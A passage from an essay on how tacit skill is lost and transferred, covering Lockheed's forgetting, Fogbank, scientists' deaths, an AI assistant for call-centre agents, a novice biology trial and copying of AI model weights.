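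The equation also implies that experience levels off if output is steady. At two planes a month, it stops growing at the equivalent of 50 planes, because the factory then loses 4% of 50, or two planes' worth, every month. If output drops to one plane a month, experience falls towards 25 and labour per plane eventually rises by about 55%, even though production never stops.

This makes it worth building planes in quick succession. Benkard calculated that making a single model at 40 planes a year instead of 20 would have cut average labour per plane by 13%, though Lockheed would have needed enough buyers.

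### Who forgot?

These figures could be right even if nobody at Lockheed forgot anything. The company laid off workers when orders fell and often could not rehire them. Its union contract also let senior workers claim better jobs as they opened and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could lead to as many as ten job changes. Lockheed could therefore employ many experienced aircraft workers who were new to their current tasks.

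Individuals forget too. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) paid people to spend four to eight hours learning tasks that included taking a mechanical apparatus apart and putting it back together. They returned up to 114 days later. How much they had learned and how long they had been away explained 71% of the differences between people in how much slower they were than their earlier progress predicted. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separated staff turnover from individual loss of skill at ambulance companies and found that the individual losses were sizeable.

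Benkard's records don't show how much of Lockheed's loss came from each of these causes. Some workers spent four weeks on a single assembly, so even those who stayed may have gone a long time between repetitions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* reports that Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had analysed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, raised the possibility that a slowdown can also disrupt a factory in ways unrelated to memory. The 4% a month is best read as the combined effect of losing people, moving them around and leaving them out of practice.

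### A second shift that did not start from scratch

If a factory's skill were mostly in its workers, a new crew should have to go through the same learning process again. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) tested this in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, at a car assembly plant that had just redesigned its car and reorganised its production line. They tracked nearly 200,000 cars over a year, using a computer system that recorded problems at hundreds of points on the line.

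The first shift made about 70 defects per car when production began in August. Eight weeks later the plant averaged roughly 20, and by the end of the production year around 10. Separate inspections of finished cars also showed a large improvement, so the drop was not just a result of workers reporting fewer problems.

The second shift started seven weeks after the first, with new workers whose only training was a week of watching the first shift. They made fewer defects than the first shift from the start, and their defect rate averaged 5–10% lower over the year. The first shift's defect rate rose by roughly 15% while the second built up to full production, possibly because the plant moved people and attention to the new crew.

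Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the plant's learning was in its equipment and organisation. They could not completely rule out that the first shift had taught the second everything in that week. But such teaching would explain only why the second shift did as well as the first, and it actually did slightly better.

Two other findings support their conclusion. The worst fifth of the assembly stations produced more than 80% of the defects, and the same stations tended to have problems on both shifts, which suggests that the task or the tools mattered more than the worker. The plant also had only slightly more defects when more workers were absent. Once somebody has adjusted an awkward tool or changed the order of two steps, the next person at that station benefits without knowing there was a problem.

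The organisation still had to learn each new product. The second version of the car started with many more defects than the first had by then, and took four weeks to catch up. The third version had about 16 defects per car over the last 12 weeks of the year, compared with 8 for the others, and its launch raised the first version's defect rate by almost 30%. Lockheed also had to relearn some of its work when it changed models. Only about 70% of what it had learned on the original TriStar carried over to the L-1011-500, so the first L-1011-500 needed about 25% more labour than another original TriStar would have.

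### Why the car plant and Lockheed differed

The car plant added its second shift while the original workers, managers and engineers were all still there, whereas Lockheed lost people and then had to rebuild its workforce. The second shift shows that new workers can use the knowledge of an organisation that is running normally, but not that this knowledge would survive if the plant closed and everyone left.

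Workers also repeated tasks more often at the car plant. A shift there could make 2,000 or more cars a week, so a newcomer could repeat a short task thousands of times within a few weeks, while some jobs at Lockheed came up only every few weeks. Benkard noted that researchers had by then documented forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which relied heavily on labour and had relatively high turnover.

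Levitt and colleagues estimated that the car plant lost 3–7% of its experience a week, a surprisingly high rate that would leave only 3–20% after 45 weeks without production. But allowing for this loss hardly improved the model's fit. When output is fairly steady, an economist can't easily tell slow learning without forgetting from faster learning with some forgetting. The estimate for Lockheed is more trustworthy because its output was uneven.

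Moving a factory can also destroy skill. Lockheed moved production of another aircraft, the P-3 patrol plane, in the middle of a production run, and Benkard calls the effect "disastrous." Lockheed later moved production again between two runs and had little trouble, because there was no working routine left to interrupt.

### Fogbank

An organisation can also completely lose the ability to make something, at least for a time. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The United States stopped making it in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. Later it decided to refurbish its W76 warheads, which meant producing Fogbank again.

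The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, knew it would struggle to make the material because it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute.

The agency carried out none of this properly. The new plant opened about a year late, the agency didn't use the pilot plant as planned, and it turned to a substitute only late in the process. In March 2007 engineers thought they had a working process, but the material had problems in final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The agency made Fogbank a major priority that September. It eventually succeeded, after $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year to the refurbished warheads.

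GAO and NNSA disagreed about whether NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. GAO blamed the difficulty partly on lost knowledge, because NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. In a reply that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe and described the trouble as normal for a complicated new production line, but admitted that retirements had made the job harder.

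They could both be partly right, because a recipe can be incomplete without anyone knowing it. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps to design and maintain the warheads, published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, in 2009. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a short note by a campaign group, identifies the role of an impurity as the article's main point. The impurity had mattered to the original product without its makers realising. This is unrecognised knowledge in Collins's sense, and even a complete set of the original instructions would have left it out.

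Keeping the original staff might not have solved this directly, since they didn't know about the impurity either. But a plant that stays running can keep making good material by habit, with the same suppliers and steps, and if a change spoils the product, staff can check what they just altered. After a break of more than a decade, the new team had to work out which of many differences mattered.

It is unclear how much of the delay came from lost skill. GAO thought the agency might have avoided the extra cost and delay if it had followed its own plan. Few records or experts remained, so we can't tell from this episode whether good records would have been enough without the experts. Some people had cited the difficulties to argue that the United States should design new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones, while Nukewatch drew the opposite conclusion from the eventual success.

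### Can a technology be uninvented?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had warned of this kind of loss in 1995, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Drawing on the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers, they argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on physics and also on judgement that people learn by working with experienced colleagues. This challenges the common view that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the physics is public. If all design work stopped and the last designers retired without successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the skill. A test ban could have a milder version of the same effect, because new designers would never see how their judgements turned out.

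They called this uninvention only in a qualified sense, because a later generation would know that the thing was possible, which the first inventors did not, and would have better general science and equipment. Fogbank supports this qualified version of their argument. The skill was expensive to recover, but the agency did recover it, and said the new material was at least as good as the old. Polanyi's claim that an art unused for a generation is "altogether lost" is too strong for this case, although the break was shorter than a generation and a large, well-funded organisation still existed to recover the skill.

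The laboratories now try to prevent such losses. A magazine issue from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes changes in how the laboratory trains weapons staff and its research centre for preserving knowledge.

### When an eminent scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) examines the co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died while still active in research. It compares them with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who were still alive. An unexpected death has little to do with how well a co-author's own work was going, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the death.

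After an eminent scientist died, co-authors' publication rates, weighted by journal influence, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. A co-author who would otherwise have written 20 papers of similar quality would write one or one and a half fewer. The loss is modest for each co-author, but an eminent scientist may have dozens of them.

The researchers then compared co-authors' losses to find out what the dead scientist had been giving them. The drop was largest among people who worked on the same topics as the scientist. Co-authors in the same place and those who had worked with the scientist most recently did not clearly lose more than others, as they should have if the main loss were skilled hands-on help or a technique that needed demonstrating in person. There was also little sign of larger losses among co-authors of scientists with influence over funding, which would be expected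 if the scientist had been helping them get grants.

This suggests that co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas. Advice on which problem to attack, or why a result looks wrong, may draw on much tacit knowledge, so losing ideas is also partly losing skill. But a laboratory that loses such advice can still perform its experiments. Most of these co-authors were trained scientists who could still run their own laboratories, and the study counted publications rather than testing what the co-authors could do. A technique could have vanished without affecting the totals if its users switched to another one.

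### Professors dismissed by the Nazis

Students have more to lose than co-authors because they are still learning. In 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts. Göttingen, one of the best departments in the world, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many other departments lost none.

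In *Quality Matters*, Fabian Waldinger (2010) compared what happened to doctoral students in mathematics departments that the dismissals hit hard and in those they spared. He measured the quality of a department's professors by how often other mathematicians cited their work. The table shows how much an increase of one standard deviation in that quality affected a student.

| Outcome for the doctoral student | Effect of better professors |
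|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Became a full professor | 10 percentage points more likely |
| Had any citations over a lifetime | 16 percentage points more likely |
| Number of lifetime citations | 6.3 more |

A student whose department lost its best professors suffered the same effects in reverse. These effects are much larger than the losses among American co-authors, although the two studies measure different things.

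Good supervisors teach students how to choose a problem and recognise a promising proof, which is hard to learn from a textbook. They also know editors and write letters to hiring committees, and publishing in a top journal and becoming a professor could both depend on such help. The citation results are harder to explain by contacts alone because they cover a whole career, but contacts can lead to a good first job, which gives a mathematician more time and better colleagues. Waldinger's study is strong evidence that students need good teachers, but it doesn't separate the skills teachers passed on from the other help they gave.

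Established scientists did much better. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger used data from 1925 to 1938 on the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed at German universities. Those who lost colleagues in their department were about as productive afterwards as those who lost none. Even losing very distinguished colleagues made no detectable difference. Some of those who stayed may have gained money or promotions from the vacancies, which could hide a small loss of productivity.

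Collaboration seems to have mattered more than proximity. An earlier version of the same study found that losing a co-author of average quality, wherever that person lived, reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Co-authors depend on each other for ideas and particular skills, while people who share a building may have little to do with each other's research. The remaining co-author also loses time abandoning or finishing joint projects, even if no knowledge is lost.

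### Buildings, successors and outsiders

A university department can suffer badly when it loses scientists, even if those who remain work as well as before. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. The same percentage loss of buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

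Much of the initial drop in a department's output occurs because the scientists who leave no longer publish there. But most of them would have retired long before the end of the period, so their missing papers can't explain why the gap lasted. Waldinger found that departments that lost eminent scientists later hired weaker ones. Good scientists help choose and recruit good successors, so a department that loses them can remain weaker even after it has filled every vacancy.

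Fields may recover more easily than departments, because they can draw on people from elsewhere. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the narrow research areas in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died, and compares them with similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the area. People who had never worked with the dead scientist published 8.6% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

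The newcomers drew on different earlier research rather than simply carrying on the dead scientist's programme. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a living leader. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the dead scientist's collaborators controlled journals or funding, or where researchers already formed a tight-knit group. In those fields, contacts that had helped insiders during the leader's lifetime could still keep outsiders away.

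The same death can therefore destroy some skill and still leave the field better off. A technique that only the dead scientist's group had mastered may disappear while outsiders make more progress with a different one. Counts of papers and citations would show the progress, but nobody would notice the lost technique unless somebody later needed it, as happened with Fogbank.

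## AI assistants that pass expert habits to human novices

Call centres lose skill because their agents keep leaving. By one industry estimate, about 60% leave each year, and each departure costs the firm $10,000 to $20,000. But a centre that answers customers by text chat can keep every conversation, including those of its best agents, after they have left. If software can learn from those conversations what the best agents did, it could suggest the same approach to beginners, who would gain skill from people they never met.

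In *Generative AI at Work* (2023; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an assistant of this kind at a large American firm that sells business software. The data cover 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answer technical questions from small American businesses. Chats average about 40 minutes, and agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong.

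### Training on labelled conversations

An AI company further trained one of OpenAI's GPT language models on the software firm's past chats. Each chat had labels for outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The AI company also marked the chats of agents the firm considered top performers. The model could learn from these examples which replies tended to lead to a good result, without anyone asking the top agents what they did. For example, top agents often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but makes them less likely to spend half an hour fixing the wrong problem.

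The AI company also trained the model to favour replies that expressed empathy and gave the right technical documents, and to avoid unprofessional language, so not everything it learned came from the experts.

The finished assistant follows each chat as it happens, suggests replies to the agent, and provides links to the firm's internal documents. The agent can use, edit or ignore each suggestion. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average.

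Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people at the AI company taught these sessions, on top of their other work. A shortage of human teachers therefore slowed the rollout of even this tool. The firm had also bought a limited number of licences. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to keep enough people answering customers, so colleagues doing the same job got the assistant at different times. In total, 1,636 agents got it.

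### Who gained

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how much each agent's output changed after getting the assistant with how much it changed among agents who didn't have it at that time, and adjusted for each agent's time in the job. On average, agents went from resolving about 2.0 problems an hour to about 2.3. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems they solved hardly changed.

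| Group of agents | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.3 (15%) |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | None |
| Weakest fifth before the rollout | +0.5 (36%) |
| Strongest fifth before the rollout | None |

The strongest agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. These agents may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written something better.

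New agents resolved about 1.8 problems an hour at first. Without the assistant, they took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Agents who had it from their first day reached that rate in two months and passed 3 after five months. Those who received it in their fifth month began to improve at the same faster rate. New agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit, though the researchers are less sure of this result.

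Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, so the comparison isn't a true experiment. The firm also ran a small randomised pilot, and the 22 agents who received the assistant in it gained about as much as everyone else did later. But the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they had to compare those 22 with all their other colleagues. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) provides better evidence that such tools cause the improvement. In that experiment, randomly chosen customer service agents at Alibaba received an AI assistant, and they identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got higher ratings from customers than agents without it.

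### What agents could do when the assistant crashed

An agent who pastes in suggested replies will look more skilled without having learned anything, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" for the faster improvement of new agents. They looked for real learning during outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, when the assistant had crashed and agents had to work without it.

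After a month with the assistant, agents were not much faster during an outage than they had been before they got it. After three months, they were clearly faster. The improvement occurred among agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start. Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions got no faster during outages, no matter how long they had used the tool.

This is evidence of learning, because agents who merely depended on the assistant should have returned to their old speed or become slower. Drivers who follow GPS directions, for instance, learn less about a route than people who use a map. The chat agents could try an unfamiliar reply and immediately see how the customer reacted. Their managers' weekly coaching sessions did not offer this, and managers often just told agents to lower a number, such as the time they spent on each chat.

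The evidence has weaknesses. Chats appeared to shorten by 15–25% during outages, compared with 10–15% when the assistant was working. Agents are unlikely to work better without the tool than with it, so the outages probably affected an unusual mix of chats. The data also show only how long those chats took, not whether agents solved the problems. And people who take advice eagerly may have improved anyway. The effect's growth between one and three months of use is more convincing, since an unusual mix of chats should affect new and experienced users about equally. But an outage of a few hours can't show how much agents would remember a year after losing the assistant.

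### Tacit skill or a better manual?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the assistant spread the best agents' tacit knowledge to the others. That would explain why the weakest agents gained most and the strongest, who already had the knowledge, gained nothing.

The agents' writing also became more alike. The researchers measured this with the same kind of similarity score that Juhász and colleagues used for patents and manuals. With the assistant, the similarity between strong and weak agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61. A single agent's chats from different months scored 0.67, so the increase closed about half the gap. Weak agents changed their writing more than strong ones did. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because the score also depends on what customers ask about.

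A simpler explanation is that the assistant worked as a better manual, which would also help the weakest agents most. It supplied links to documents, and it saved more time on the problems an agent had met least often (15%) than on the most familiar ones (10%). An agent who no longer has to put a customer on hold to look up the rules on child support deductions saves time without learning anyone's tacit skill.

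A manual doesn't so easily explain the 10% saving on familiar problems, since even new agents know how to reset a password. Customers also wrote more politely and asked for a manager about a quarter less often, so the agents had probably become better at talking to them as well as finding answers. But some of that improvement may have come from the AI company's training in empathy rather than from the top agents.

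I think both explanations are partly right. The top agents' habits were tacit in that nobody had written them down, but the assistant delivered them as written sentences, so they could be put into words. This fits Cowan and colleagues' view that much knowledge stays tacit only because codifying it costs too much. Software cut that cost, and newcomers reached a given level in a quarter of the time or less. The assistant also addresses what Collins calls mismatched salience by offering advice during the chat, when a beginner may not know there is anything to ask.

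The chat agents are a counterexample to the claim in Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* that experts have to put tacit knowledge into words before AI can use it. The agents never described their habits, but used them in conversations that the firm had kept. The claim is stronger for work that leaves no such record. Brookings quotes ChatGPT's description of its own limits as support, which is weak evidence about what such systems can learn.

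In the call centre that Sandvik and colleagues studied, structured meetings between coworkers produced gains similar in size to the assistant's, though the two studies measure different things. Unlike the assistant, which needed only chats that strong agents had already written, the meetings took up strong sellers' time.

### Paying the agents whose habits were copied

In Garicano and Rayo's model, a master can charge for knowledge because she decides how fast to release it. The chat agents could not charge this way because the firm already had their conversations. The AI assistant could pass their best methods to every colleague with a licence, whether or not the agents wanted to teach.

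Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's pay. They thought the assistant might have raised bonuses, but warned that firms commonly raise their targets when too many agents meet them. If that happened here, the top agents would lose money, because their colleagues had become faster and they had not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not check.

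The firm also has a selfish reason to pay its best agents for their contribution. Future versions of the assistant will learn from new chats, and if top agents rely on its suggestions, those chats will contain fewer new solutions. Top agents did follow more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had declined. There was no sign yet that this had harmed the tool, as agents who started later, with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as the early users had.

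Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest rewarding workers for helping to train the model. According to one manager, some contact centres already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. Paying for that work is straightforward, but it would be much harder to work out what an agent is owed for old chats, because the model combines the habits of many people.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

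In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can also teach beginners manual skills beyond the typing that chat agents do. They ran the trial because of concern that AI could help untrained people misuse biology.

The study included 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, including YouTube, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training was in safety and, before the groups were formed, in how to use AI. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which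 group each participant was in.

The non-profit Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the share of each group that completed each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
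| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The main test was whether people could complete all three middle tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a benefit from AI. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. All but one of the 22 intermediate steps were completed by more people in the AI group. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

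Hong and colleagues conclude that AI's high scores on biology tests overstate how much it helps beginners at the bench. Experts write the questions on those tests, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The group with AI rated it as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

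Inexperience with AI may explain some of the problem. For instance, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a member of the trial team points out that such a trial measures the model in combination with people's ability to use it. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

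AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%.

The group without AI also did better than expected at growing cells, with 55% succeeding using only the internet. Scientists usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, and the researchers had expected beginners to struggle because the work relies on tacit skills, such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. For this task at least, videos and repeated attempts were often enough without an in-person teacher.

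### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, traced the disappointing result to a cause other than missing hand skills. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI.

The DNA task began with choosing which materials to use, which people could do entirely on a computer. Notebooks showed that of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis made it look as though nearly everyone had a good plan and most failed at the bench, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, even though many of them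 had also requested wrong ones.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, a good part of what looked like missing tacit skill was probably bad advice, often from the AI models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

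They expect that trials with newer models could find a larger benefit, but in November 2026 they still described such trials as yet to come. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help with planning. It may remain a better guide to the practical part, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

### Recorded and unrecorded work

A chat transcript contains almost everything the customer saw the agent do and shows how the conversation ended, so a model can compare thousands of good and bad attempts at the same problem. A scientific paper, by contrast, leaves out most of what happens at the bench. Nobody could have learned from the Moscow group's publications how much grease to leave on a thread. Papers also leave out most failures. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) notes that ordinary laboratory work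 is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests based on published figures may miss. A model trained mainly on successes has less chance to learn to recognize or correct mistakes.

Advice is also harder to apply in a laboratory. A chat agent can send a suggested sentence as it stands, but a beginner at the bench has to turn the suggestion into a hand movement, which requires what Collins calls ostensive knowledge.

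The lack of records can't explain the whole contrast between the two studies, because they differed in other ways that matter. The firm's assistant had trained on exactly the job its users did, and it offered advice without being asked. The laboratory beginners used general-purpose models and had to think of the questions themselves. They were also learning unfamiliar work from scratch, and the people they were compared with could use YouTube. The lack of records probably does explain why nobody could train a laboratory assistant the way the AI company trained its chat assistant.

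Working scientists describe a similar divide. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, Scientific American, 2026) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which surveyed 637 of them. About 44% said the main bottleneck in their research had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may over-represent heavy users of AI.

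Laboratories could record much more of their work by filming experienced scientists at the bench and logging each failed attempt with its likely cause. If missing records are the main obstacle, an assistant trained on this material should help beginners far more than one trained on papers. If it doesn't, the difficulty is manual skill, which beginners will have to practice however good the advice is.

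## Copying a trained AI model compared with teaching a person

A beginner at the laboratory bench has to practise, however good the advice is. A new copy of a trained AI model has the same weights as the original, so it needs no practice to do whatever the original could do.

### Who makes the claim

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton attributes the difference to hardware. Engineers build digital computers so that the same program runs identically on any of them. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it means a model can run on another machine if its own fails. Other systems, including biological ones, learn by exploiting the quirks of their own hardware. Their knowledge is lost when that hardware fails unless a younger system learns to mimic their outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

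People can't copy each other's brain connections, so they have to use sentences. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton explains in simplified terms that the listener predicts each word and learns most when the prediction fails, so "fish and cucumber" teaches more than "fish and chips". At a 2023 conference, he said that one person takes a long time to explain quantum mechanics to another, whereas "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" (reported by Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

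The method he has in mind is averaging. Suppose *N* copies of a model each study different data, and copy *i* works out that it should change its weights by Δᵢ. All of them then adopt

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / *N*.

CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton calling this "very democratic". Developers do something very similar whenever they train a large model on many machines, which pool their changes after every step.

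Averaging the copies' weight changes works less well as a description of colleagues sharing what they learn at work. If one copy in a thousand encounters a rare fault and the others' weights don't change, the average contains only a thousandth of that copy's change. Developers also usually keep a model's weights fixed while customers use it. An instance that learns a customer's preferences can write them down for other instances, but the weights don't change until somebody trains the model again.

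Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applies the idea to companies, assuming future AI that can do basically anything a person can do. Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers as good as its best human ones, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Google could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. A central AI would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they learned, while human firms need years or decades to teach people their jobs. Patel was only 25% sure that the whole picture, including the copying, roughly described how such firms would work.

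Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that he expected AI companies to run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers. He pointed out that a company wouldn't have to train each one individually, because it could teach one, show it how the laboratory works, and then copy it.

### Forty seconds or 25,000 years

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

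10¹² × 16 = 16 trillion bits,

or two terabytes. A 400-gigabit network link can carry that in 40 seconds. A sentence carries about 100 bits, by an estimate of Hinton's that TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton* summarises. This is reasonable, since Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter. Sending the whole model in speech would therefore take 160 billion sentences. Someone who spoke one every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 25,000 years.

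These numbers are correct but greatly overstate the gap in skill. The file contains everything the model knows, including language and a great deal of plumbing and physics. A teacher doesn't have to convey any of that to an adult pupil, who can already speak, see and reason. In the earlier example, training one novice took 600 hours of an expert's time over three years. At one sentence every five seconds, that is 432,000 sentences, or about 43 million bits, which is about five megabytes. If the novice becomes an expert, those 43 million bits were enough when combined with what the novice already knew, saw and practised. The model's file is about 370,000 times larger, but that ratio doesn't measure the difference in skill.

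A model file also takes up more bits than the knowledge it holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, the trillion weights hold at most about two trillion bits of factual knowledge. For human teaching as a whole, the estimate of 100 bits per sentence is too low, because it leaves out what a pupil learns by watching, as visitors to the TEA laser laboratories did.

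Time is a better measure than bits for comparing copying with teaching. An organisation that wants another expert has to wait years to train a person, but perhaps only minutes to copy and load a model. Running a copy with two terabytes of weights would take at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so the number of copies depends on how many chips the organisation can buy and power. Patel accepts this and expects computing power to replace talent as the scarce resource.

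### Which causes of slow transfer copying removes

Human skill spreads slowly for several reasons, and copying a trained model addresses some of them better than others. The table covers the case where the original model already has the skill and the copy runs with the same software and tools.

| Cause of slow or lossy transfer | Human example | With copying | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | Rival laser laboratories kept details back | Removed inside a firm, left between firms | The weights include what an expert might withhold, but their owner can withhold the weights |
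| Mismatched salience | Glasgow's threads were too long | Removed | The copy doesn't have to know what to ask |
| Ostensive knowledge | Greasing a thread with lard | Removed between identical systems | A model that controls a different robot would have to adjust |
| Unrecognised knowledge | The impurity in Fogbank | Reduced | Copying preserves habits nobody has noticed, but not conditions outside the model |
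| Uncognised knowledge | Forming sentences | Removed | Nobody has to know how the model does it |
| Incentive to teach slowly | Ten-year apprenticeships in Garicano and Rayo's model | Removed inside a firm | The model can't bargain over the pace, though its owner can bargain over access |
| Teachers' time | 15 years to get from ten experts to 1,000 more | Removed | The original can keep working |
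| Loss at each handover | The flint chains lost the benefit of teaching by the fifth student | Removed | Software can check that every bit matches |
| Death and departure | Fogbank's makers retired | Reduced | The file survives if somebody keeps it and can still run it |
| Acquiring the skill in the first place | Years of training and practice | Left | Somebody still has to train the original |
| Local context | A newcomer to a codebase | Reduced | One copy can learn it for the others, but only at that site |

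Copying is most useful for the knowledge that is hardest to write down, because a copied model does whatever the original did, and nobody needs to understand how. Repeated copying doesn't lose anything either, because the tenth copy of a file is identical to the first.

Secrecy may become more important. Patel points out that General Motors could hire any number of Tesla engineers without getting Tesla's driving model or the data behind it, and expects such models and data to protect firms from competitors when they can no longer rely on scarce staff. A company can sell the use of its model to millions of people without giving any of them the weights, whereas the laser laboratories had to let visitors in for them to learn.

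A model's skill can also be lost, much as a retired expert's is, if its owner deletes the model or loses the software needed to run it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly. Other people can keep their own copies of an open model's weights.

### Copying a factory without understanding it

Intel came closer than most human organisations to copying a skill without understanding it. The company develops each new way of making chips in one factory and then moves it to others. Engineers at the receiving factory used to be able to install newer machines or improve individual steps. These changes looked sensible, but the new factory often took a long time to match the old one's share of working chips.

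Intel's answer was a policy called Copy Exactly, which McDonald described in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998). The receiving factory copies everything that might affect the chips, unless copying is physically impossible or a change offers an overwhelming advantage. Engineers then compare the inputs to each machine at the two factories, such as gas flows, then what the machine does to the silicon, and finally how the finished chips perform. When the results differ, they look for the cause, even if the new factory's results seem better.

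Chipmaking has hundreds of steps, and nobody can be certain which details matter. Copying every detail avoids having to find out, just as laser builders who copied a whole apparatus didn't need to know about inductance. It also transfers what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge.

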